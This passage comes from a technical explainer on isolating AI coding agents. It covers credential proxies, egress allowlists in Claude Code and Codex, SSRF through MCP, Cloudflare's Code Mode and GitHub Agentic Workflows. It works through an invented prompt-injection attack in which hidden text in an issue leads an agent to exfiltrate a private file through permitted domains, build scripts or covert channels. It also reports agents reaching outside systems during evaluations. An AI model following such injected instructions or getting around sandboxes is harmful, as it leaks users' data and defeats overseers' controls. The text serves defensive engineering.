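Moving keys from many sandboxes into one proxy also puts them all in one place. Infisical's proxy needs permission to read every key its agents use, and it keeps active agents' keys in memory. An attacker who breaks into the proxy could take all the keys, whereas one who breaks into a sandbox with a key in its environment gets only that key. The proxy can also read the decrypted traffic, including any private code or customer records in it.

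The certificate authority is also valuable to attackers, because anyone who can sign certificates with it can impersonate any website to the agents that trust it. Infisical keeps the main signing key on its own server, or on the customer's if the customer runs the software, and gives each proxy a substitute that expires after seven days. A stolen substitute therefore works for a week at most, unless the attacker still controls the proxy when the proxy gets a new one.

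Using a proxy is usually still worthwhile. It runs fixed code, so it won't follow instructions hidden in the text it forwards, such as a request in an issue to print its keys. It can have ordinary software flaws, but a company can patch and monitor one proxy more easily than a hundred sandboxes that each run whatever code an agent has just written or downloaded.

Operators can also reduce what one break-in would expose. An earlier version of Infisical's documentation described a ready-made role that let the proxy read every secret in a project, and suggested a custom role for tighter limits. Test and production systems can have separate proxies, each with access only to that system's keys. Agents with different jobs should have different identities. If they share one, each agent can use every key that any of them needs, and the logs can't show which agent made a request.

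## What does restricting an agent's network access guarantee?

Docker's proxy checks a request's destination before adding a key. A similar check can also protect data. An agent with unrestricted internet access can send a private file to any server that accepts it, and it doesn't need a credential to send the file to an attacker's server.

Egress control restricts which outside destinations a program may contact. Under default-deny egress, a sandboxed program can contact only the destinations on an allowlist. If the sandbox works, the program can't send data directly anywhere else, whatever the model has read. This guarantee doesn't cover programs outside the sandbox or limit what the sandboxed program sends to destinations on the allowlist.

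### One route out

Default-deny egress needs a barrier around the program and a proxy outside it. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the operating system provides the barrier. On Linux, each sandboxed shell command runs in its own network namespace, a kernel feature that can cut a process off from the machine's network. According to Anthropic, the command can get out only through a Unix domain socket (a channel between programs on the same machine) that leads to the proxy. On macOS, a system framework called Seatbelt blocks all connections except those to the proxy.

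Suppose the invented coding assistant is in this sandbox and reads issue 12 with `curl`, a command-line program that sends web requests:

1. `curl` finds the proxy's address in an environment variable and asks the proxy for a connection to `api.github.com`.
2. The proxy compares that name with its lists of allowed and denied domains.
3. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its network address and connects. Otherwise it refuses, or waits for someone to decide.
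4. `curl` and GitHub agree on encryption with each other, and the proxy passes the encrypted data back and forth.

With Infisical's launcher, a program could ignore the proxy environment variables and connect directly. Here that fails, because the proxy is the only route out. Legitimate programs that don't use the proxy settings, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, also can't connect, even to an allowed host.

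### What encryption hides

How narrow a rule can be depends on how much of the request the proxy can read.

| What the rule covers | Example | When the proxy can check it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | `203.0.113.7` | Always | Many sites can share one address, and addresses change |
| Domain name | `api.github.com` | When the program gives the name to the proxy | The program can name one site and contact another |
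| Method and path | `GET /repos/acme/website/issues/12` | Only if it can read the request unencrypted | A method that looks like reading can also send data |
| Content | The text of a comment | Only if it can read the request unencrypted | An attacker can have the data encoded or reworded |

By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the name of the site a program asks for and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to get around this check with domain fronting, which relies on many websites sharing the servers of a large hosting network. A program can ask the proxy for a permitted site on such a network, then use the encrypted connection, which the proxy doesn't read, to request a different site on the same servers.

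A proxy also has to decrypt encrypted traffic to enforce rules about which web methods an agent can use. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for reading. This mode turns off SOCKS5, a protocol that can carry almost any kind of connection through a proxy, because the proxy can't tell whether an encrypted connection is being used only for reading.

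Even with decryption, a request's HTTP method is only a rough guide to what the request does. A GET request can carry private data in its URL. Cloning a Git repository over HTTPS normally involves a POST request, although cloning changes nothing on the server. A rule that allows only read methods such as GET can therefore block a harmless download and still let data out.

### Why file access matters

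A misled agent that can't contact the attacker's server might get another program to do it. For example, if the agent can write to `.bashrc`, a script that runs when the user opens a terminal, it can add a command that uploads the user's private files. The next time the user opens a terminal, the command runs outside the sandbox, with the user's network connection.

File restrictions also need network restrictions to protect credentials. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including files that contain credentials, and mainly restricts where they can write. If the network were open, a single command could send out the user's SSH keys.

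Claude Code's sandbox also protects some files inside the project folder, including its own settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at moments such as a commit. Codex similarly makes the `.git` and `.codex` folders read-only. But neither product can protect every file that might run later, because a coding agent is supposed to edit build scripts and tests. If a misled agent adds an upload command to a build script and the developer then runs the build in an ordinary terminal, the sandbox won't block the upload. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises treating changes to such files as sensitive. The developer has to review the changes before running the build, or run the build in a sandbox too.

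Some files are connections to other programs. For example, programs control Docker on a machine through the Unix socket `/var/run/docker.sock`. According to Anthropic, letting a sandboxed command use this socket effectively gives the command access to the whole machine.

### The settings in Claude Code and Codex

The two products have different defaults. The table combines Anthropic's documentation with OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Agent internet access*. Bubblewrap is an open-source program that starts other programs with a restricted view of the system, and seccomp is a Linux feature that limits which requests a program can make to the kernel.

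| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Network access at the start | Allowlist is empty | Off | Off once setup has finished |
| What enforces the limits | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, a separate sandbox on Windows | Containers that OpenAI manages |
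| What the user can open | Chosen domains | The whole internet, or chosen domains if the proxy is also on | Chosen domains, a preset list or the whole internet |
| What these limits don't cover | Built-in file and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools | Setup scripts |

#### Claude Code

When a sandboxed command needs a domain that isn't on the allowlist, the result depends on Claude Code's permission mode. Normally, Claude Code prompts the user. In auto mode, the model lists the hosts that the command needs, and a separate classifier model reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, Claude Code allows those hosts for that command only. In `bypassPermissions` mode, commands can contact any host that the settings don't explicitly deny.

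Auto mode therefore makes the network boundary depend partly on a model's judgment again. An attacker can open a connection by getting the agent to request a plausible-looking host that the classifier approves. The `strictAllowlist` setting prevents this by refusing every host that isn't on the list, without a prompt or review.

The model may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, where the sandbox's file and network limits don't apply. The user approves the retry in some modes, and the classifier approves it in auto mode. If a rule already allows the command, such as one that allows every `curl` command, the retry runs without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns these retries off.

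The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. If a sandboxed command prints a private file, the text enters the model's context, and the model can pass it to the built-in web-fetching tool or to an MCP server, neither of which uses the sandbox's network rules. Those tools have their own permission rules, but a user who has written a list of allowed domains may not expect to need them. To cover everything with one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox program.

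#### Codex

On the user's computer, Codex needs approval for commands that require the network. The user can set `network_access` to true, which gives commands unrestricted internet access. Restricting them to chosen domains requires a separate feature, `network_proxy`, which is off by default. Once it is on, it blocks every outside destination until the user adds rules to allow some, and a rule that denies a domain overrides any rule that allows it.

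Protection also varies by operating system. On native Windows, the stronger of two sandbox modes can use firewall rules and separate, low-privilege user accounts. The fallback mode has weaker network isolation.

Codex cloud runs each task on OpenAI's machines in two phases. Setup scripts run first, with internet access and any secrets the user has configured, so they can install packages. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default with no internet access. This keeps the secrets from the agent, though a malicious package could still steal them during setup.

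OpenAI's policy for its own staff permits known destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's sample configuration blocks `pastebin.com`, where anyone can publish text, and limits web searches to an index that the company maintains, so that Codex doesn't fetch live pages.

### Permission for a domain is not permission for a purpose

OpenAI illustrates the danger of open internet access with a bug report much like the invented issue. The report includes an instruction to run a command that sends the project's latest change to `httpbin.org`, a public testing site. An allowlist without that site would block the request.

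The attacker could instead choose a destination on the allowlist. The list has to include the code-hosting service, which accepts data as well as providing it. A read-only token would stop the assistant from posting the private file as a comment, but the hidden paragraph could supply a token for the attacker's own account and tell the assistant to upload the file to a repository the attacker owns. The proxy allows the upload because it goes to `api.github.com`, and GitHub accepts it because the attacker's token is valid.

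Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out, but it is hard for a coding agent to work without one. Codex cloud offers a preset list of 71 domains that developers commonly need, including `github.com` and package registries such as `npmjs.org`, to which anyone with an account can upload. Willison approved of OpenAI's decision to turn internet access off by default, but worried that any of the 71 domains might let data out. PromptArmor says that researchers have demonstrated such leaks through the preset and that they still work. GitHub likewise always allows its own coding agent, Copilot, to contact the hosts it uses to work with GitHub.

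#### Narrower rules

A proxy that can read the request can apply narrower rules. Their effects on the two versions of the attack differ:

| Rule at the proxy | Private file posted as a comment with the user's token | Private file uploaded with the attacker's token |
|---|---|---|
| Allow `api.github.com` | Succeeds if the token can write | Succeeds |
| Also replace any credential the agent sends with the user's | Succeeds if the token can write | Fails, unless the user's token can write to the attacker's repository |
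| Also allow only `GET` requests | Fails | Fails |
| Also allow only the path of issue 12 | Fails, and the assistant can't fetch the private file | Fails, and the assistant can't fetch the private file |

Credential replacement prevents an agent from using an attacker's token only if the proxy overwrites whatever credential the agent sends. Claude Code's optional credential replacement changes only placeholders, so it would presumably forward an attacker's token unchanged. Even a proxy that overwrites the authorization header can miss a token elsewhere in the request, such as in the URL.

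Path rules are stronger because they can limit the assistant to roughly the requests the task needs. They also take more work, because someone has to know which paths those are, and the service has to use different paths for different operations. GitHub's GraphQL interface uses the same path for every query and every change. If the user wants the assistant to comment on issue 12, the rules must allow a POST request to that issue's comments, and the comment can still contain anything the assistant has read from the local disk.

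NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) describes another way to narrow rules, in which OpenShell pairs each destination with the programs that may contact it. A rule could let `git` contact the code-hosting service but block `curl`, or a script the agent has just written, from doing so. This limits what unfamiliar code can do, but a misled agent can still upload files with `git`.

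### Requests to internal addresses

Egress rules usually concern destinations on the public internet, but an attacker may be more interested in a machine on the private network that the victim's software can reach but the attacker can't. Getting the software to send that machine a request on the attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

An MCP client is exposed to this attack during the OAuth process, when it fetches a metadata document from an address that the server supplies. A malicious server can supply any address it likes. Suppose the client runs on a rented cloud machine:

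1. The server refuses the request and gives `http://169.254.169.254/latest/meta-data/` as the metadata address.
2. The client fetches it. On the major clouds, `169.254.169.254` is an internal service that gives a virtual machine information about itself, which can include temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account.
3. The reply isn't the document the client expected, so the client reports an error.
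4. If the details of that error reach the malicious server in a later request, the attacker gets the credentials.

The attack can do harm even if the reply never reaches the attacker. Differences in error messages can reveal which internal machines exist, and a client that sends a POST request to a supposed token address may change something on an internal service. The host application makes these requests without involving the model, so a sandbox around the agent's shell commands doesn't stop them.

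The Model Context Protocol guidance requires clients that run on servers to consider this risk and recommends several defences:

- **Require HTTPS** for OAuth addresses, except on the developer's own machine during development. This would reject the address in the example, which starts with `http`.
- **Block private and reserved addresses**, including `10.0.0.0/8` and `169.254.0.0/16`. Developers should use an existing library to recognize them, because attackers can write the same address in octal or hexadecimal to confuse a homemade check.
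- **Check redirects.** A harmless-looking address can redirect the client to an internal one, so the client should apply the same rules to each new address.
- **Send the requests through an egress proxy** that refuses internal destinations, such as the open-source program Smokescreen.
- **Use the same address for the check and the connection.** Otherwise an attacker can use DNS rebinding to switch a domain to an internal address between the two.

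Blocking domain names that lead to private addresses is difficult to get right. Codex's proxy looks up each domain before allowing it and blocks those that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI says this only reduces the risk of DNS rebinding. To eliminate the risk, the connection would have to use the exact address that passed the check. OpenAI advises users who expect hostile domain records to also enforce network rules at a lower level. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that lead only to local addresses, including the cloud metadata address, but it connects to allowed names on a company's private network, which some users need.

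MCP servers can be vulnerable too. In a June 2026 Internet-Draft (a proposal anyone can submit for discussion as an internet standard), Mohiuddin considers servers with a tool that fetches web addresses. Text hidden in an issue could lead the model to pass `169.254.169.254` to such a tool, and the server would make the request from its own network. Authorization servers that accept Client ID Metadata Documents have a similar problem, because they have to fetch an address supplied by an unknown client.

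### Testing the isolation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had reached other organizations' systems during evaluations the companies had intended to isolate. Operators therefore have to verify isolation rather than assume it from a configuration file.

Ordinary settings can mislead in the same way. If a package that its sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. Codex on macOS instead refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy. But a list of allowed domains in Codex doesn't restrict anything if `network_proxy` is off.

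A user can test the boundary by having the agent try to cross it. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to run the test commands, because commands that the user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox and so don't test it. One useful test is `curl --noproxy '*' https://example.com`, which tries to connect without the proxy and should fail. The agent can also request a domain that isn't on the list through the proxy, request the cloud metadata address, and try to fetch a forbidden site with each tool that runs outside the sandbox.

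The tests need repeating after updates. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed hostname pointed to, including local addresses, so the same allowlist gave less protection than it does now.

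## Can a model write code against its tools without gaining wider access?

An allowlist still lets a sandboxed program send any data to the permitted sites. A stricter sandbox has no network connection at all. The program can reach outside services only by calling functions that the host supplies, such as `read_issue`, and the host makes the connection. Much of the interest in this design comes from its lower use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

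### Why developers let models write programs

With ordinary tool calls, the model usually reads every tool's description before it starts work, and reads each result before passing it to the next call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that fetches a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a customer record in Salesforce. The model reads the transcript as the result of one call and writes it out as an argument of the next. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes when copying the text. A program can instead keep the transcript in a variable and pass it from one function to the other, so the model never has to read it.

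An agent connected to thousands of tools may process hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool descriptions before it gets to the user's request. A model that writes programs can instead look up only the functions it needs.

Varda and Pai also report in *Code Mode* that agents can handle more tools, and more complex ones, when the tools look like a programming interface. They suggest this is because models have trained on code from millions of real projects but only on contrived examples of tool calls. Their post announces a product of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and doesn't include measurements.

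### What arbitrary code can do

With tool calls, a model can request only the operations on the host's list, but a program it writes can do anything its environment allows. If the host ran the model's programs with a developer's permissions, a misled model could do as much harm by writing code as it could with a shell.

Running each program in an environment where dangerous commands have nothing to act on is safer than having the host scan the program for them. A program can assemble a dangerous command from harmless-looking pieces while it runs, so a scan beforehand can miss it.

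### How Code Mode works

Cloudflare's design, called Code Mode, works like this when the host runs the programs:

1. The host fetches the tool list from each connected MCP server. It converts each schema into a function declaration in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that specifies what kind of data a function takes and returns.
2. The host gives the model these declarations and a single tool, which runs code.
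3. The model writes a program that calls the functions.
4. The host runs the program in a new isolate, a separate JavaScript environment inside V8, the engine that the Chrome browser uses.
5. When the program calls a function, the function's name and arguments go to the host. The host adds the access token and sends the call to the right MCP server.
6. The result goes back to the program. When the program ends, the host passes its output to the model.

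An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and needs only a few megabytes of memory, so the host can create one for each program and then discard it. It has no file system or environment variables, so an attacker can't use injected text to extract secrets from them. Calls to `fetch()` and `connect()`, which would normally open network connections, produce errors.

A developer can weaken these defaults by having the host route outside requests through its own service or put values in the isolate's environment. Any program the model writes could read a key placed there. The isolation also depends on V8 and Cloudflare's platform, and a flaw in either could let a program escape the isolate.

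### One program on two sides of the boundary

Suppose the user asks the invented coding assistant which of three issues mention phones. The model could write this program:

```js
async () => {
  const found = [];                                  // SANDBOX
  for (const number of [12, 15, 19]) {               // SANDBOX
    const issue = await codemode.read_issue(         // SANDBOX waits for HOST
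      { repo: "acme/website", number });
    if (issue.body.includes("phone"))                // SANDBOX
      found.push(issue.title);                       // SANDBOX
  }
  return found;                                      // SANDBOX, result goes to the model
}
```

Each call to `read_issue` runs a function that the developer wrote for the host:

```js
async function read_issue({ repo, number }) {        // HOST
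  if (repo !== "acme/website" || !Number.isInteger(number))
    throw new Error("Not allowed");                  // HOST
  const response = await fetch(                      // HOST
    `https://api.github.com/repos/${repo}/issues/${number}`,
    { headers: { Authorization: `Bearer ${token}` } });
  return response.json();                            // HOST, result goes to the sandbox
}
```

The variable `token` exists only on the host. Printing it from the model's program would fail because the isolate has no variable of that name.

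The program returns only titles, so the hidden paragraph in the body of issue 12 never enters the model's context. This protection depends on the task, since a model asked to summarize issue 12 has to read the body.

The host's function has to check its arguments because they come from code the model wrote. Without the check on `number`, the program could pass `../../payroll/contents/salaries.csv` as the issue number, and the resulting web address would lead to a file in another repository.

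A carelessly written host function could leak the token. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Codemode* documentation joins a path from the program directly to `https://api.example.com` and attaches the token. Unless something else rejects the path first, the path `.attacker.com/` would produce the address `api.example.com.attacker.com`, and the host would send the token there. Varda and Pai's claim that the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys" is a fair description of the isolate, but it also requires the host's code to be correct.

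### A binding as a capability

In the example, `codemode` is a binding, an object through which the program reaches something outside the isolate. A binding resembles a capability in the security sense, because the program can use an operation only if the host has given it a reference to that operation. The program can't gain access to other functions by writing their names.

A binding also can't leak as text the way an access token can. If a program prints `codemode.read_issue`, that name gives no access to an outsider who reads it. The program's own reference to the binding disappears when the isolate is destroyed.

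Varda and Pai consider bindings cleaner than filtering proxies. A proxy's operator has to work out which web requests a permitted operation needs, and the model has to write code without being told which requests the proxy will block. With a binding, the program may call any function the binding provides. But someone has to write those functions, as with an MCP server's tools, and existing programs such as `gh` won't run in the isolate.

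A binding is less like a capability when its function takes the name of a resource as an argument. If `read_issue` accepted any repository the token can access, a misled model could name a private one, and naming an object would again be separate from having authority over it. A stricter binding would fix the repository in advance, so the program could supply only the issue number, as in `read_issue({ number: 12 })`. Cloudflare's API lets the host attach such fixed values when it creates a binding.

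### Thousands of operations behind two tools

Cloudflare's API has over 2,500 endpoints, each an address for an operation. Carey's *Code Mode*, a later post with the same main title, describes an MCP server that offers all of them through two tools. The `search` tool runs a program that searches the API's specification and returns only the matches. The `execute` tool runs a program that can call any endpoint through one function, `cloudflare.request()`.

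In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from floods of malicious traffic. The agent's first program narrows the specification to ten endpoints. After four tool calls, the agent has also read the site's existing protection settings.

By Cloudflare's own measurement, ordinary tool definitions for the whole interface would take about 1.17 million tokens, while the two tools take about 1,000. These figures exclude the programs the model writes and the search results it reads. Carey also notes that the ordinary definitions would not fit in the context of the most advanced models, so the comparison is with a server that nobody could use. Claude Code already avoids loading every definition by searching for relevant tools, although each tool it finds still takes up tokens.

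Measurements of whole tasks show smaller but still large savings. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested three open-weight models in a simulated company with 42 tools:

| Model | Ordinary MCP: success rate | Code mode: success rate | Ordinary MCP: tokens per task | Code mode: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
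| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

The small improvement in Gemma's success rate could be chance. When Rai gave Qwen a catalogue of 2,000 tools, ordinary MCP overflowed the model's context and Qwen failed all ten tasks. It completed nine with code mode.

The results depended heavily on the handwritten notes Rai had added about what each function returns. Without them, Gemma's success rate in code mode fell to 66.4% and Nemotron's to 16.0%, both well below their rates with ordinary MCP. The TypeScript in Varda and Pai's example gives almost no information about what the functions return, so a developer who relies on automatic conversion may not see the same benefit.

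Rai's tools were simulated and returned results instantly. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used ten real MCP servers and three older OpenAI models, including GPT-4o. Code execution again needed fewer tokens and model turns, with similar work quality in most settings. Code execution did worse on some tasks that combined three servers, typically because the program left out a condition. An agent that makes one call at a time can notice such a problem and adjust.

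### What a single `execute` tool hides

Many hosts control agents by requiring approval for some tools. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex uses a tool's annotations (labels such as "read-only") or a configured mode to determine whether an MCP call needs approval. *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (2026) describes a Codex mode that runs read tools without asking and prompts the user before running write tools.

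These controls can't distinguish between actions that share one tool. Cloudflare's `execute` can list a customer's domains or delete one, and its label has to cover both. Approving `execute` permanently allows every action. If the user has to approve each call, they see a program instead of the name of an operation. A gateway that filters calls by the `Mcp-Name` header can't separate the actions either, because the header is `execute` for all of them.

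In the invented attack, the assistant steals the private file with two calls, `read_file` and `post_comment`. With code execution, one program can do both, so the user has one chance to refuse instead of two. A program can also repeat an action, so a single approval could cover overwriting the main branch of all 40 repositories. Even a user who reads the program carefully may miss this if it works out the repository names while it runs.

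A sandbox doesn't prevent such misuse. Felendler and colleagues got agents to take harmful actions with permitted tools, without escaping the sandbox. In one attack, a malicious server put instructions in an error message, and the model followed them when it rewrote the failed program. Ordinary MCP clients also pass error messages to the model, so their exposure to this attack probably differs only in degree, although Felendler and colleagues consider it exclusive to code execution.

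A host that runs the program itself still receives every function call and can check each one. If the program runs on the server instead, as with `execute`, only the server receives those calls.

#### Limits inside the binding and at the service

Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns that "code execution does not replace authorization" and tells developers to enforce permissions inside the functions that carry out the calls, before anything changes. The `read_issue` function above does this by rejecting requests for other repositories. For `cloudflare.request()`, the check would have to examine the method and path of each request.

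The service can also set limits. When a user connects to Cloudflare's MCP server, they select permissions, and the server receives a token with only those permissions. If the token only allows reading settings, a program using it cannot delete a domain.

Code Mode originally left out tools that needed a user's approval, because it couldn't pause a program to wait for an answer. In the current version, as Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains, a function can require approval:

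1. The program reaches the function. The host records the call and stops the program.
2. The application shows the user the function's name and its actual arguments.
3. If the user approves, the host runs the program again from the beginning. Calls that already happened return their recorded results instead of running twice.
4. The host carries out the approved call, and the program continues.

The user therefore sees the operation itself, even if the program computed the arguments. On the second run, the program must make the same calls in the same order, or it ends with an error. If the user refuses, earlier calls stay in effect. The application can request a rollback, but this reverses only calls to functions for which a developer has written an undo operation.

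### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's proposal, published in November 2025, presents each tool as a code file in a folder. The agent lists the folder and opens the files for the tools it needs. In Anthropic's example, which is a favourable case, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. On web research benchmarks, Anthropic reports that adding programmatic tool calls to basic search tools reduced input tokens by 24% and improved performance by 11%.

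The agent in this proposal can also save intermediate results and working functions as files for later use. This avoids repeated work, but a function written under the influence of hostile text could then run during another task. Cloudflare is stricter and lets only the developer's application, not the model, save programs for reuse.

In *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison writes that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because he finds command-line programs and code libraries more effective. Command-line programs also let an agent discover operations as it needs them. Carey objects that they require a shell, which gives an attacker many more opportunities than an isolate does.

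#### Keeping private data out of the model's context

Anthropic points out that intermediate results stay in the execution environment by default. If a program copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet to Salesforce, the model sees only what the program prints or returns.

This makes accidental disclosure less likely, but a misled model can still write a program that prints the whole spreadsheet. The program can also pass the spreadsheet to a function that posts messages, and the data would then reach outsiders even though the model never read it.

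For more sensitive data, Anthropic suggests having the MCP client replace names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model sees them. The client restores the real values when the program passes the placeholders to another tool. This works whatever program the model writes. As with OpenShell's placeholders for keys, the client also needs rules about which destinations may receive the real values, and Anthropic says developers can use the mechanism to set them.

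Anthropic also cautions that running generated code requires a secure sandbox, limits on resources and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

#### Approval for each call

Anthropic later announced a product version, programmatic tool calling, in *Advanced tool use*. The model's program runs in a container and can call only the tools that the developer has enabled for programs in the `allowed_callers` setting. When the program calls a tool, the program pauses and Anthropic sends the developer's application an ordinary tool call, marked as coming from a program. The application runs the tool and returns the result.

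The application can therefore check every call by name and arguments, as it would without code execution. A developer who doesn't want programs to delete anything can leave the delete tool out of `allowed_callers`, so the model has to request each deletion separately.

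## How do these parts fit together in one deployed system?

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which is in public preview, combines most of the designs described so far. It runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs in response to repository events, such as a new issue. A team writes the task in plain language, and the agent carries it out without anyone watching.

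In an ordinary Actions job, every program on the virtual machine (VM) can read the same environment variables and configuration files, including any keys in them. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues used issues and pull requests to extract keys from three other agents that ran in Actions, one of them GitHub's own. GitHub warns that teams who run a coding agent directly in such a job often give it more permission than the task needs. In Agentic Workflows, the agent is supposed to have no keys and no way to write to GitHub directly.

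### What GitHub assumes about attackers

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes an attacker who takes over an untrusted component, such as the agent's container, and makes it do anything its privileges allow. The attacker may try to read or corrupt other components' memory, communicate over unintended channels, misuse permitted ones, or confuse the software that controls the job by departing from the expected steps. A model misled by prompt injection counts as one more compromised program, so the isolation doesn't depend on the model resisting the injection.

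GitHub assumes that attackers can't break the hardware or the cryptography, and it treats side channels and covert channels as out of scope. A side channel reveals a secret indirectly, for example through how long a computation takes. A covert channel carries information through something not meant for communication, such as the timing of permitted requests.

Covert channels are the more serious omission for agents. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's web-fetching tool used a similar principle, getting the model to spell out a user's details through its choice of links. A misled agent could try the same with any permitted website whose access logs the attacker can read.

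### Three layers

GitHub divides its defences into three layers, each intended to limit the damage if a layer above it fails.

The substrate, the lowest layer, consists of the VM, its kernel, the software that runs containers, and three privileged containers that control how the other parts connect. It keeps those parts separate even when one of them runs an attacker's code. To defeat the substrate, an attacker needs a flaw in one of its components or in the hardware.

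The configuration layer determines which containers exist, what each can connect to and which tokens each receives. GitHub calls the tokens "imported capabilities" because they limit what a part can do to outside systems. If a company supplies a token for 40 repositories when the program needs only one, the substrate still isolates the container that holds the token, but the program inside can read all 40.

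The planning layer divides a job into stages and sets the permissions for each stage and what it can pass to the next. Configuration can allow comments on issues, but only the plan ensures that a check runs before a comment is posted. If an attacker takes over one part, the plan limits the damage to the stage where that part runs and whatever that stage can pass on.

### The containers and their secrets

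| Part | What it relies on | Secrets it holds | What it can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The other parts, which treat it as untrusted | None, by design | Allowed domains and the MCP gateway, both through the firewall, and the model through the API proxy |
| Network firewall (privileged) | The VM, the container software and the list of allowed domains | None in GitHub's description | Allowed domains and the gateway |
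| API proxy (privileged) | The VM, the container software and its routing settings | The model provider's token | The model provider |
| MCP gateway (privileged) | The VM, the container software and the list of servers | The MCP servers' credentials and the key that clients present to the gateway | The servers it starts, and any remote servers on the list |
| Each MCP server | The gateway that starts it | Its own service credential | Its service, within its own list of domains |

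The firewall sets network rules that send the agent's web traffic through a filtering proxy. It then drops its permission to change those rules and starts the agent.

The API proxy lets the agent use the model without having a copy of the provider's token, much as Docker's proxy does for GitHub. But the API proxy doesn't check which program in the agent's container is calling it, so a script written by a misled agent could run up the company's bill with the model provider.

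GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* requires every local MCP server to run in a container, and the gateway won't start one as an ordinary program. The container confines a malicious server far better than running it with the user's own permissions would. The gateway holds all the servers' credentials at first, then passes each one to the server that needs it. In a sample configuration from GitHub, the GitHub token goes into the GitHub server's container as an environment variable. An attacker who takes over that server can misuse its token but can't read the other servers' credentials. The configuration can also limit a server's tools, for example by allowing `issue_read` and blocking `delete_repository`.

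GitHub now calls its containerized MCP server the legacy default for reading from GitHub. It recommends `gh-proxy` mode instead, in which the agent uses the `gh` command-line program and no GitHub MCP server has to start. Other MCP servers still go through the gateway.

### Why the agent's container isn't empty

A coding agent needs compilers, interpreters, scripts and the repository's files, which make its container harder to secure than an empty one. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a blog post from March 2026, describes keeping secrets from such an agent as "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Installing all the tools inside the container would repeat the setup that Actions already does on the VM and require the firewall to allow more websites for the downloads.

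GitHub instead lets the agent use files from the VM. According to the blog post, the system gives the container read-only access to the VM's whole file system, then covers selected folders with empty ones. The documentation describes a narrower set of read-only system folders, plus a home folder and a temporary folder that the agent can change.

Covering selected folders only hides secrets that are in those folders. If a setup script saves a key elsewhere, the agent may be able to read it. A job can also save a cache for later runs to restore, and a misled agent might be able to leave hostile instructions there for the next run.

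### One job, from trigger to comment

Suppose the company with the 40 repositories wants an agent to comment on issues in its public repository, `acme/website`. A developer writes this workflow:

```yaml
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [assigned]
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
tools:
  github:
    github-token: ${{ secrets.ORG_READ_TOKEN }}
    min-integrity: none
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
---
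Summarize this issue in a comment. Check our other
repositories for related work.
```

The `github-token` line supplies a token that can read the company's private repositories. The `min-integrity` line lets the agent read text from anyone.

A compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow. It rejects invalid settings and pins third-party components to exact versions. In strict mode, the default, it also blocks wildcard domains and write permissions for the agent. These checks don't require the developer to justify the broad read token.

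The stranger then files issue 12 with its hidden paragraph, and one of the company's automations assigns the issue to an employee, which triggers the workflow:

1. A pre-activation job checks whether whoever triggered the workflow has a suitable role. The company's automation passes. The stranger only wrote the issue, so this check doesn't stop the hidden paragraph.
2. An activation job cleans the issue's text. It replaces links to untrusted domains with `(redacted)` and converts HTML tags to plain text. If the stranger hid the paragraph in an HTML comment, `<!-- fetch the file -->` becomes `(!-- fetch the file --)`. A person could now see the instruction, and the model can still read it.
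3. The agent job starts the containers and runs the agent with read-only permissions. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it requests the private file. The default token would not allow this, but the developer's token does. Unless another rule restricts which repositories the agent can read, the file enters the model's context.
4. The model calls a tool to post the comment. This tool belongs to a subsystem called safe outputs, which only saves the proposed comment in a file. If the model tries to upload the private file to the attacker's website instead, the firewall refuses the connection.
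5. A fixed program searches the job's saved files for the exact values of the workflow's secrets and masks any it finds. The private file isn't one of those secrets, so it stays in the proposed comment.
6. A detection job gives the proposed comment and the original prompt to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If it reports a threat, the workflow stops before posting anything.
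7. If the second agent reports no threat, a safe output job posts the comment. This job has permission to write to issues. It runs fixed code, which enforces limits on the kind, number and content of the writes. The developer allowed a comment, so the private file can now reach the public page.

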